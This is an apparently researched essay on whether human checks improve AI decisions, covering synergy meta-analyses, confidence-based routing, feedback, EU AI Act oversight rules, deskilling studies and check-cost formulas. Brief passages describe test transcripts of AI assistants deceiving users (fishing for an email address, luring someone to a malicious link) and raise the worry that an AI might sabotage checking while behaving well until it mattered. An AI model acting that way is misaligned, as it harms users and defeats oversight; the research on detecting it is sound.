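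Using both methods does not make the dispute between them needless, although many practitioners told Grove and Meehl that it did. When the methods disagree about a particular prisoner, the parole board still has to either release the prisoner or not.

You can tell a language model about the leg, which you can't do with these formulas. The flat buyer who smells damp can type that in and ask for a new answer. The buyer can then contribute an observation, as the psychiatrists did well, without having to decide how much it should count. This doesn't help if the buyer fails to mention a fact or the model gives the damp the wrong weight.

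### People and AI together

Most of the older studies compared a person with a formula. To find out whether a human check helps, researchers also have to test the person and the machine together. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for small samples.

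They found augmentation of 0.64 and synergy of −0.23. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, people would have gained 6.4 points from having the AI, but the pair would have scored 2.3 points less than the better of the two working alone. The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were more accurate than the AI, synergy was 0.46, and where the AI was more accurate, it was −0.54. One team of researchers had used the same set-up for different tasks, with an equally accurate AI:

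| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both experiments, combining human and AI judgments could have improved accuracy considerably. If their errors were independent, at least one of the two was right about 88 per cent of the reviews and 95 per cent of the birds. People working with the AI came close to that limit on the birds, but on the reviews they did worse than the AI alone. Thomas Malone's explanation, quoted in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment and when to trust the AI's. That is plausible, though the experiments didn't test it directly. If he is right, human checks are less likely to help with tasks people are bad at, which are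 the ones they most want a machine's help with.

In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update to the earlier review. AI agents carried out the update, and it covers only generative AI. It shows the same pattern, although the two reviews have almost no studies in common.

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for synergy | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

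The intervals for synergy overlap a lot, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that people have become worse at working with AI. Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers calculate synergy. They compare the human-AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and that higher score may be partly luck. If person and AI were equally good, and each average came from 50 people or trials, the higher score would be too high by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to explain −0.35.

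In the update, augmentation was larger when the AI was stronger than the person. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because someone who mostly copies a much better adviser improves a great deal but still does worse than the adviser. Both augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI divided the work, though the 2024 review had found only three experiments that assigned parts of the task to each in advance. The flat buyer could divide the work by phoning the surveyors while the machine searches the minutes.

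These findings about what helps are exploratory. A researcher who tests ten irrelevant features of a set of studies has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one that looks significant at the usual 0.05 level. The p-value for the link between division of labour and synergy was 0.031. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, such as using easier tasks.

The averages are a poor guide to any one case. Over 90 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so some pairs did far better than −0.35 and some far worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone. Researchers who skip that test can report that their tool helps people without finding out whether adding a person improves on the tool alone.

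### Sending only some questions to people

In nearly all the experiments in the 2024 review, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. Another approach is to accept the machine's answer when its confidence is high and have people decide the remaining cases.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took its most common verdict, accurate or inaccurate. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. The AI was right 87.7 per cent of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 80.6 per cent of the time.

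On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while people were right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the people's verdicts there added

$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5)\approx 1.6$$

percentage points, for a total of 89.3 per cent. When people could also see the web searches and quotations the AI had collected, but not its reasoning or verdict, the total rose to 91.3 per cent. Showing them the reasoning and the verdict made them worse than unaided people on sentences the AI had got wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences they reported results for, which flatters the method a little, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

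Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether this works more widely. They used questions on expert knowledge, long documents, puzzles, web searches and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the majority of the human raters 49.9 per cent. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions. If these figures all describe the same questions, 1,000 of them would divide up like this:

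| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 410 | 279 |
| AI wrong | 89 | 222 |

A perfect sorter would send people the 89 questions that only they got right, leave everything else to the AI, and score 68.9 + 8.9 = 77.8 per cent. The best real combination scored 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9, or about four questions out of 952.

Sending a batch of questions to people helps only if the batch contains more of the 89 questions that only people got right than of the 279 that only the AI got right. A random batch would contain about three of the 279 for each of the 89, and the AI's confidence was too weak a signal to reverse those odds. Low confidence indicates that the AI may be wrong, but many of the questions that confused the AI confused people too. On 122 questions where its confidence was especially low, the AI was right 37.7 per cent of the time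 and people 35.2 per cent. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 53.3 per cent, so people got some of these questions right when the AI didn't, but the confidence score couldn't identify which ones.

On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence scores didn't help show when it was wrong. One way to test such scores is to pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher score. This happened about 81 per cent of the time across a mixed set of 191 questions, but about 50 per cent of the time on the deception transcripts, as it would if the scores were random. Recalibrating can't fix this. If answers scored at 90 per cent are right 60 per cent of the time, one can relabel every 90 as 60, but that doesn't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

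On some of these transcripts, people and the AI noticed very different things. People caught an assistant steering the conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, and the AI caught suspicious links disguised as teaching materials. Routing questions to people or the AI by the kind of question might work better than routing them by confidence. All 12 web search questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed only a single fact, such as the oldest film Catherine Deneuve had produced. But Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns afterwards, in small numbers of questions, and nobody has yet used them to route new ones.

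Dividing each question into parts can also go badly wrong. Xu and colleagues had the AI split questions into subtasks, answer those it was sure of, and give the rest to people. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get someone to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The AI split this into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and deterring cats, none of which was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method got every deception question in the low-confidence test set wrong. Even when people answer their subtasks correctly, the machine may have left out the subtask that matters.

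The study has limits. The raters weren't specialists, and a chemist would presumably have corrected more of the chemistry answers. It tested only one small, outdated model. Its chance of detecting a true gain of 0.4 points was only about 5 per cent, so the gain could easily be zero. A better model would probably leave people less to add, though. Xu and colleagues left out a set of simple factual questions because the AI got 98.3 per cent of them right, so a perfect sorter could have added at most 1.7 points.

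### Combining answers when the AI's accuracy is unknown

Someone who knew exactly how an AI's errors related to their own could give its answers the right weight, and would gain whenever those answers contained new information. People rarely know how the errors are related. They can easily get a thousand forecasts from a model and compare them with their own, but they can't tell how good the forecasts are until they learn what happened.

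Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when a person in this position can still be sure of gaining on average. Suppose the buyer and an AI each estimate next year's repair bills for many buildings. In the simplest version of the model, the buyer can find a weight for the AI's estimates that is guaranteed to help if and only if

$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

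Here $\theta$ is the true bill and $\phi_H$ is the buyer's estimate, so the fraction is the share of the variation in the buyer's estimates that is just error. The symbol $\delta$ stands for the lowest covariance the buyer considers possible between the AI's estimates and the true bill, and $\gamma$ for the highest between the AI's errors and the buyer's. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.

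If the two sets of errors are unrelated, or tend to go in opposite directions, $\gamma$ is zero or less, and the buyer can gain from any AI that is at all informative. If they share errors, $\gamma$ has to be low enough for the buyer to be sure of gaining. When $\delta$ is 0.5, that means below 0.2 if 40 per cent of the variation in the buyer's estimates is error, and below 0.05 for an expert with only 10 per cent error. So the better the person already is, the less error they can share with an AI of unknown quality and still be sure that it helps.

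Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The human and model errors were positively correlated, at 0.96 for a large set of forecasting questions and 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a real surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. They also prompted the models to argue against the obvious answer or look for what people might have missed. One of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative. In that case, the combined forecast had an error about 6 per cent lower than the best use of the human forecasts alone.

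That comparison is with the person alone, so the pair may do worse than the AI alone even where the guarantee holds. The guarantee is also very cautious, since a buyer who thinks an AI is probably good can reasonably use it without being sure of a benefit.

### Whether people can learn to do better

People can reduce this uncertainty by finding out, case by case, whether the AI was right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 review looks discouraging largely because most of its experiments gave people no chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that a typical experiment had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included any conditions with such feedback.

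Synergy was 0.30 when people got both feedback and explanations from the AI, but −0.31 when they got explanations without feedback. The two plausibly work together because an explanation gives the person something to judge, and feedback shows which explanations tend to come with wrong answers.

I̶t is a promising result but a fragile one.

The estimate of 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have had better synergy for other reasons. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

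Other evidence is mixed. In the bat-and-ball experiments, people who got pay and feedback followed far fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, yet they scored no higher with the chatbot than without it. At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues repeated their test after the raters had had more practice, and the accuracy of individual raters working unaided had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The AI's quotations no longer helped them, and seeing its full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Sending the low-confidence sentences to unaided people still beat the AI alone, at 90.3 per cent.

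Many people who check machines for a living get poor feedback on their decisions. A doctor who overrules an AI's reading of a scan may see a biopsy result a week later, but a parole board that refuses a prisoner never learns whether that prisoner would have reoffended, so it can overrule a formula for years without finding out that the formula was right. The flat buyer will get feedback on only one roof.

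### Rules that require human oversight

Some laws require human oversight whether or not it improves accuracy. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A mortgage lender's system for scoring the flat buyer's credit counts as high-risk, but the buyer's private use of a chatbot doesn't.

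Under the original Act, this would start to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone bound by the article should check which date now applies.

Article 14 also says that overseers should be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the machine. That is sensible, but general warnings have had little effect in experiments. A lender could follow the article by having a clerk approve each score after reading it. If the clerk is less accurate than the system, sees its score first and never learns who repaid, the research gives little reason to expect better decisions and some reason to expect worse ones. The lender could check this by testing the system alone, the clerk alone and the two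 together on old loans whose outcomes it knows.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 60 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm 36 per cent of them. If both make mistakes on the same blurred photographs, the figure could stay close to 60. A second reviewer can also cause more true matches to be rejected. If each reviewer rejects 10 per cent of true matches, up to 20 per cent will go unconfirmed.

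There are good reasons for a human check that don't depend on average accuracy. Jain and colleagues point out that people are right by definition about what they want, and that their wishes change. An AI can predict those wishes, but somebody has to ask people what they are. Jain and colleagues also worry that a future AI might deliberately sabotage the checking. A record of high accuracy would offer little reassurance against this, since a system could behave well until it mattered. People can commit sabotage too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against it.

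A human check can also benefit the person the decision affects. Suppose a lender's system refuses a buyer a mortgage because of a missed payment, but the payment was missed because the bank had frozen the account by mistake. Somebody at the lender has to be able to hear this explanation, confirm it and change the decision. This job is much narrower than reviewing every score, and it suits people better because the applicant brings them the missing fact. It also gives the buyer someone to hold responsible. Blaming the reviewer for a mistake is fair only if the lender allows enough time to look at the case, since a clerk with ten seconds per refusal has little chance of catching one.

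## Whether relying on machines weakens unaided thinking

A clerk who reviews credit scores has to know how to judge borrowers, which people mostly learn by doing it. If a machine does the judging, experienced clerks may get worse at it and new ones may never learn. Researchers test for this by taking the machine away and measuring how well people perform. They have found both losses and gains.

### After a quarter of an hour of help

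*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, some of whom were randomly assigned an AI assistant. In the first experiment, everyone had 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 and could get a correct answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning for the last three. The control group did all 15 alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treated skipping a problem as giving up.

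| Final three problems | Right, after AI | Right, control | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues tried to keep only people who could do basic fractions by dropping anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass this test by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If all 49 would have got 20 per cent of the last problems right, including them would shrink the gap from 17 points to about 4.

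The second experiment corrected this by giving everyone three easy problems before anyone had the AI and dropping people who got all three wrong. This removed about 12 per cent of each group. The control group also had a sidebar that later disappeared, but it only repeated solutions they had already seen. This time the gap was 6 points. The AI group skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

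In the third experiment, 168 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, a US college entrance test. The AI group had help with five questions and then did three alone. They got fewer of those three right than the control group and gave up more often, so the effect isn't limited to arithmetic.

These results don't necessarily mean that anyone lost an ability. In the second experiment, the control group had practised on 11 problems and seen the solution whenever they got one wrong, while many people in the AI group had copied the AI's answers. The AI group may simply have learned less. Some may also have been annoyed at losing the AI's help, and they had little reason to persist, since their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that after getting answers in seconds, people find ordinary effort slow. They tested people immediately, so it isn't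 known whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers got 65 per cent of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 per cent right, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so the hint-seekers may have been keener or more able. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it had worked without help, like the control group, yet they got 89 per cent right, 12 points more. That is hard to explain unless they were better at fractions to begin with, although all the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems.

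### Learning something new

In an earlier trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with their textbooks and notes, some with GPT-4 set up like an ordinary chatbot, and some with a version that gave hints prepared by teachers.

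Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17 per cent worse on an exam without it. Pupils with the hints did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well as the control group in the exam. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, warns that this result suggests, but doesn't establish, that hints can prevent the harm. The result does show that a teacher can't judge what pupils have learned by how well they do with the AI switched on.

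Adults learning at work can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, the developers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

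Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people into groups by how they had used the AI. The groups that relied on it to write or fix their code, twelve people in all, averaged between 24 and 39 per cent on the quiz. The groups that asked it about concepts or had it explain the code it wrote, also twelve people, averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. The highest average came from a group of two, who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood. These groups are tiny and, as in the fractions experiment, people chose for themselves how to use the AI.

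In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found gains from an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and let a randomly chosen half use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored about 63.5 per cent and the others 56.3. A week later the scores were 53.9 and 50.0, and the students who had been allowed AI also wrote better essays without it.

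The AI group spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Students who had the AI write for them handed in better essays on the day but had lost that advantage a week later. This fits the other experiments, but only 9 per cent of the AI users, probably about seven people, used it that way.

The students' payment depended on their results, and both groups spent the same time learning on average. Shen and Tamkin had paid their developers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, and Liu and colleagues paid people regardless of their answers. Perhaps people learn less with AI mainly when they have little reason to learn. That wouldn't explain the results for the Turkish pupils, who presumably cared about their maths grades. The subject may matter too, since a clear explanation can teach someone what carbon capture is, but people get better at fractions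 by practising.

Most of these tests came within a week. The longest delay was in a 2025 trial by André Barcaui with 120 students. According to Fan, those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

### AI tutors over weeks and terms

Trials in real courses last longer. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed the AI tools, including simulated clients for students to interview and coaches that asked them questions. A random draw decided which classes got the tools immediately and which waited a term. Li and colleagues compared how much the two groups' scores changed on exams taken without AI.

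The classes with the tools improved more, though the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, at 0.02 to 0.51 standard deviations. Students in the other classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home. If so, the trial shows that a teacher's tools work better than whatever students already do, but it gives little evidence on whether students would learn more with no AI.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an eight-week trial of the company's own tutor with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone, whose teachers used it in half of their weekly maths lessons. Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning* equates the pupils' gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This implies that pupils in those countries usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year, so the gain is smaller than the number of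 years suggests. *One Click Away* reports much smaller gains in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils used the practice website Khan Academy with a tutor set to coach them without giving answers.

Having people think before they see a machine's answer may help them notice its mistakes, but it doesn't always help them learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke had 334 university students prepare for an exam in which they were paid for good results. Some could use an AI tutor throughout, some could use it only after reading the material by themselves, and some had only the textbook. Both groups with the tutor did better than the textbook group, but students with unlimited access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

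| Trial | AI that students used | Change in scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Tools their instructors had designed | +0.26 |
| Google, Sierra Leone | Tutor in teacher-led lessons | +0.26 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Tutor while revising | +0.23 |
| *One Click Away* | Tutor that coached on Khan Academy | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year |

### Doctors who already had the skill

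Students are still learning, so these trials can't show whether experts lose a skill they already have. Colonoscopy offers better evidence on that question. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, some before the doctors' clinics introduced it and some after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before to 22.4 per cent after, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*.

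That would be a serious loss if AI caused it, but nobody assigned the doctors at random, and other things may have changed too. For instance, once a clinic has AI, the patients examined without it may differ from those examined with it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could have missed other differences. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the result as a reason to investigate further, not a demonstrated effect.

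In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent before AI to 39.5 per cent with it, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss. For the six experienced doctors, the rates were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent, with no significant changes.

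This result is reassuring but doesn't refute the earlier study. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from about 28 to 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. AI also didn't help these doctors find more polyps while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

### Homework since ChatGPT

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, a maths website where students practise and take placement tests. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a problem that requires dragging points on a graph is much harder to give to one. If students were using AI to avoid the work, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to the time they spent on graph problems after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

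The time students spent fell by 26.9 per cent over eleven quarters among college students and 31.3 per cent among high school students. Ten-year-olds showed no change. On placement tests, the drop disappeared when someone was supervising.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at whether students still knew the material. On supervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take the share of students getting a problem right from 60 per cent to about 53 per cent. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use could explain both changes.

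But the two changes could have different causes. Cheating during the test would alone explain the rise on unsupervised tests. The fall on supervised tests might come from something else that makes word problems harder, such as students reading less well than they used to. Rismanchian and colleagues did not observe who used AI, and they measured study time in one group of students but analysed test answers from another. AI is still a likely cause of at least part of the fall, given what happened to the Turkish pupils.

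*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of the competitive programming website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use went with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. Perhaps the best programmers use AI to practise more and others use it to practise less. Alternatively, people who were losing interest in improving may have turned to AI.

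### Brain recordings and surveys

Some of the most quoted studies in this debate can't show that unaided thinking has declined. In 2025 Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. Those who used ChatGPT had the weakest signs of different brain regions working together, and many couldn't quote from the essay they had just written.

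The recordings show that people's brains worked differently while a machine helped them write. Almost any help would do the same, and the difference doesn't show that they became less able to write unaided. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it. Their brain signals were weaker than those of people who had written unaided throughout. But only nine people had switched from ChatGPT, and the comparison group had already practised writing unaided three times.

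Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI tools more scored lower on a questionnaire about critical thinking. Younger people used AI more and scored lower, so age could account for some of the link, and temperament could too. Suppose half of people enjoy hard thinking, and 20 per cent of that half use AI heavily, compared with 60 per cent of the other half. Then 25 per cent of heavy users would enjoy hard thinking, compared with 67 per cent of light users, even if AI had never changed how anyone thinks.

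Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 people to describe times they had used AI at work. Participants reported thinking less critically when they had more confidence in the AI, and more critically when they had more confidence in themselves. Rudrajit Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 students and found that those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less reflection and critical thinking in their coursework.

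Both surveys relied on what people said about their own thinking. Neither tested people's reasoning without AI or included a follow-up a year later to see whether it had got worse. Someone who puts less effort into an email because an AI has drafted it may be saving that effort for something harder. The surveys are more useful as evidence of when people choose to think less, and the link between thinking less and confidence in the AI is consistent with the experiments on following wrong answers.

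### What nobody has measured over years

Fan couldn't find any large-scale study that links a person's use of a general chatbot to that same person's unaided ability. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but they don't test their users afterwards. Researchers test people, but usually no more than about a thousand, and for a term at most. The ALEKS data cover nearly three years since ChatGPT appeared, but they come from different students at different times, so they can't show how any one student's ability changed.

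Nobody knows whether the small losses in the short experiments add up with daily use, level off, or disappear once people adapt. Nobody has measured how quickly a lost skill comes back. The experiments also tested people on the task they had just had help with, so they don't show whether someone who has AI do their fractions, or even most of their reading, becomes worse at judging a news story.

Fan proposes linking users' chat records, with their permission, to tests they take without AI, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. This could work over months but would be harder over years, because few people would stick to the version they were given and the AI would have changed by the end. The Turkish pupils, for example, used a model from 2023 that is now long out of date.

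### Whether it matters if the tool is always there

Few people can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds, because every phone has a calculator. The same reasoning could apply to colonoscopy. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In a hospital that always uses the AI, that gain may reasonably matter more than how well doctors would do without it.

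Rismanchian and colleagues think a chatbot is different from a calculator. A student who multiplies with a calculator still has to work out what to multiply, but one who pastes the whole problem into a chatbot doesn't. They also write that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines caused no similar decline in what students remember, but they cite no study for this. Liu and colleagues add that some skills are worth having because others depend on them. Adults may never need to add fractions by hand, but children who can't do it will struggle with algebra.

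The usual reply to the calculator argument is that people need the skill to check the machine. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results support this. The gap between the two groups was largest on debugging, or finding what is wrong with code, which a developer has to do when the AI's code fails. Developers in the group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which is probably how they learned.

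But checking sometimes takes much less skill than doing the work. Anyone who can multiply can check the solution to an equation by putting the number back in, and the flat buyer can compare a quotation with page 212 without being able to draft a lease. Skill also becomes less useful for checking as machines improve. Suppose a skilled person corrects 60 per cent of a machine's mistakes but wrongly changes 1 per cent of its right answers. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, checking raises accuracy to about 97 per cent. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, checking lowers accuracy slightly, to 98.6 per cent.

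Somebody still has to check that the machine is right 99 times in 100. The researchers who tested chatbots on election rules had to be able to work out the right answers themselves. The flat buyer doesn't need to understand service charge clauses as long as enough property lawyers do, but lawyers learn to read leases by reading them. A law firm that gives all its lease reading to a model may lose little at first, because its senior lawyers learned before the firm used it. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers' unaided work improved after they had used an AI drafting assistant, but junior lawyers' did not.

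## When a check is worth its cost

A lawyer who checks a model's reading of a lease may catch a mistake, but may also change something that was right. The check takes time either way. Deciding whether it is worthwhile requires rough estimates of all three.

The expected benefit of a check is $pdL$, where $p$ is the chance that the machine's output is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check catches the mistake, and $L$ is the loss if the mistake stands. If 5 per cent of a model's summaries contain a serious mistake, a clerk catches 60 per cent of those mistakes, and each uncaught mistake costs £1,000, the average benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × £1,000, or £30 per summary.

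The clerk will sometimes overturn a summary that was right. Let $f$ be the chance of that and $M$ the loss from it. If the clerk overturns 2 per cent of right summaries, and each costs £1,000, the harm is 0.95 × 0.02 × £1,000, or £19 per summary. Finally, let $c$ be the cost of the check itself, say £10 of the clerk's time. The check is worth it when

$$p\,d\,L-(1-p)\,f\,M>c$$

Here the left side is £30 minus £19, or £11, so checking just pays.

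Now suppose a better model gets only 2 per cent of its summaries wrong. The same clerk then has fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil. On average, the clerk saves £12 per summary and does £19.60 of harm, so the firm would lose £7.60 per summary even if the clerk worked for nothing.

It is natural to think that a check must be worthwhile if enough is at stake. But if both losses rise from £1,000 to £1 million, the check on the better model does £7,600 of harm per summary instead of £7.60. When $L$ and $M$ are equal, they cancel out, and a free check helps only if

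$$p>\frac{f}{d+f}$$

Before pay is counted, this clerk's break-even point is 3.2 per cent, whatever the stakes. With £1,000 at stake, the clerk's pay raises it to 4.8 per cent. Higher stakes bring it back towards 3.2 per cent, but never below. Checking the better model would be worthwhile only if a missed mistake cost more than a false alarm. If a false alarm still cost £1,000 ($M$), a missed mistake ($L$) would have to cost more than about £2,470.

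### Factories and hospitals

Factories have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming said that a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and should otherwise inspect none (Baudin, 2017). Deming's rule is the rule above for a perfect inspector, with $d$ at 1 and $f$ at 0. It would set the clerk's break-even point at 1 per cent, which is much too low for someone who misses 40 per cent of mistakes and raises false alarms.

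Deming's answer is to inspect every part or none because he assumed a stable process, in which every part is equally likely to be defective. Papadakis notes that this assumption requires continuous monitoring, and describes factories that kept inspecting every part because defects never became rare enough to stop. An AI model that its maker updates without notice isn't stable in this sense.

Medical testing is a closer match, because medical tests also miss illnesses and raise false alarms. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes Pauker and Kassirer's "test threshold", the probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat. It has the same form as the rule above with $c$ at zero. In one study, the threshold for hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis was 8.2 per cent if the patient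 was stable and 0.08 per cent if not. Leaving tuberculosis untreated is far worse for an unstable patient, while the harm of unnecessary treatment doesn't rise as much, so here higher stakes do make testing more worthwhile.

Pauker and Kassirer also had an upper threshold, above which a doctor should treat without testing. Similarly, if a machine's summary is very likely to be wrong, throwing it away is better than paying someone to check it. If throwing away a correct summary costs the firm £1,000 and throwing away a wrong one saves it £1,000, then with the clerk's original numbers the firm should accept summaries unchecked when $p$ is below 4.8 per cent, check them when it is between 4.8 and about 70 per cent, and throw them away when it is higher.

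### Estimating how often the machine is wrong

The most direct way to estimate $p$ is to check a random sample of outputs carefully. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 300 outputs would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. So if we find no errors in 300 outputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1 per cent. More generally, if we find no errors in $n$ outputs, the upper limit on the error rate at the same confidence is about $3/n$.

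The firm with the clerk wouldn't need a sample as large as 300. Finding no errors in 100 summaries would put the error rate below 3 per cent, low enough that the clerk's checks do more harm than good. A firm that handles thousands of summaries a year can easily check that many, but a person buying one flat can't.

The sample proves less if the person checking it misses mistakes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials that report no side effects, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the clerk catches only 60 per cent of mistakes and finds none in the 300 summaries, he can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.7 per cent, rather than below 1 per cent.

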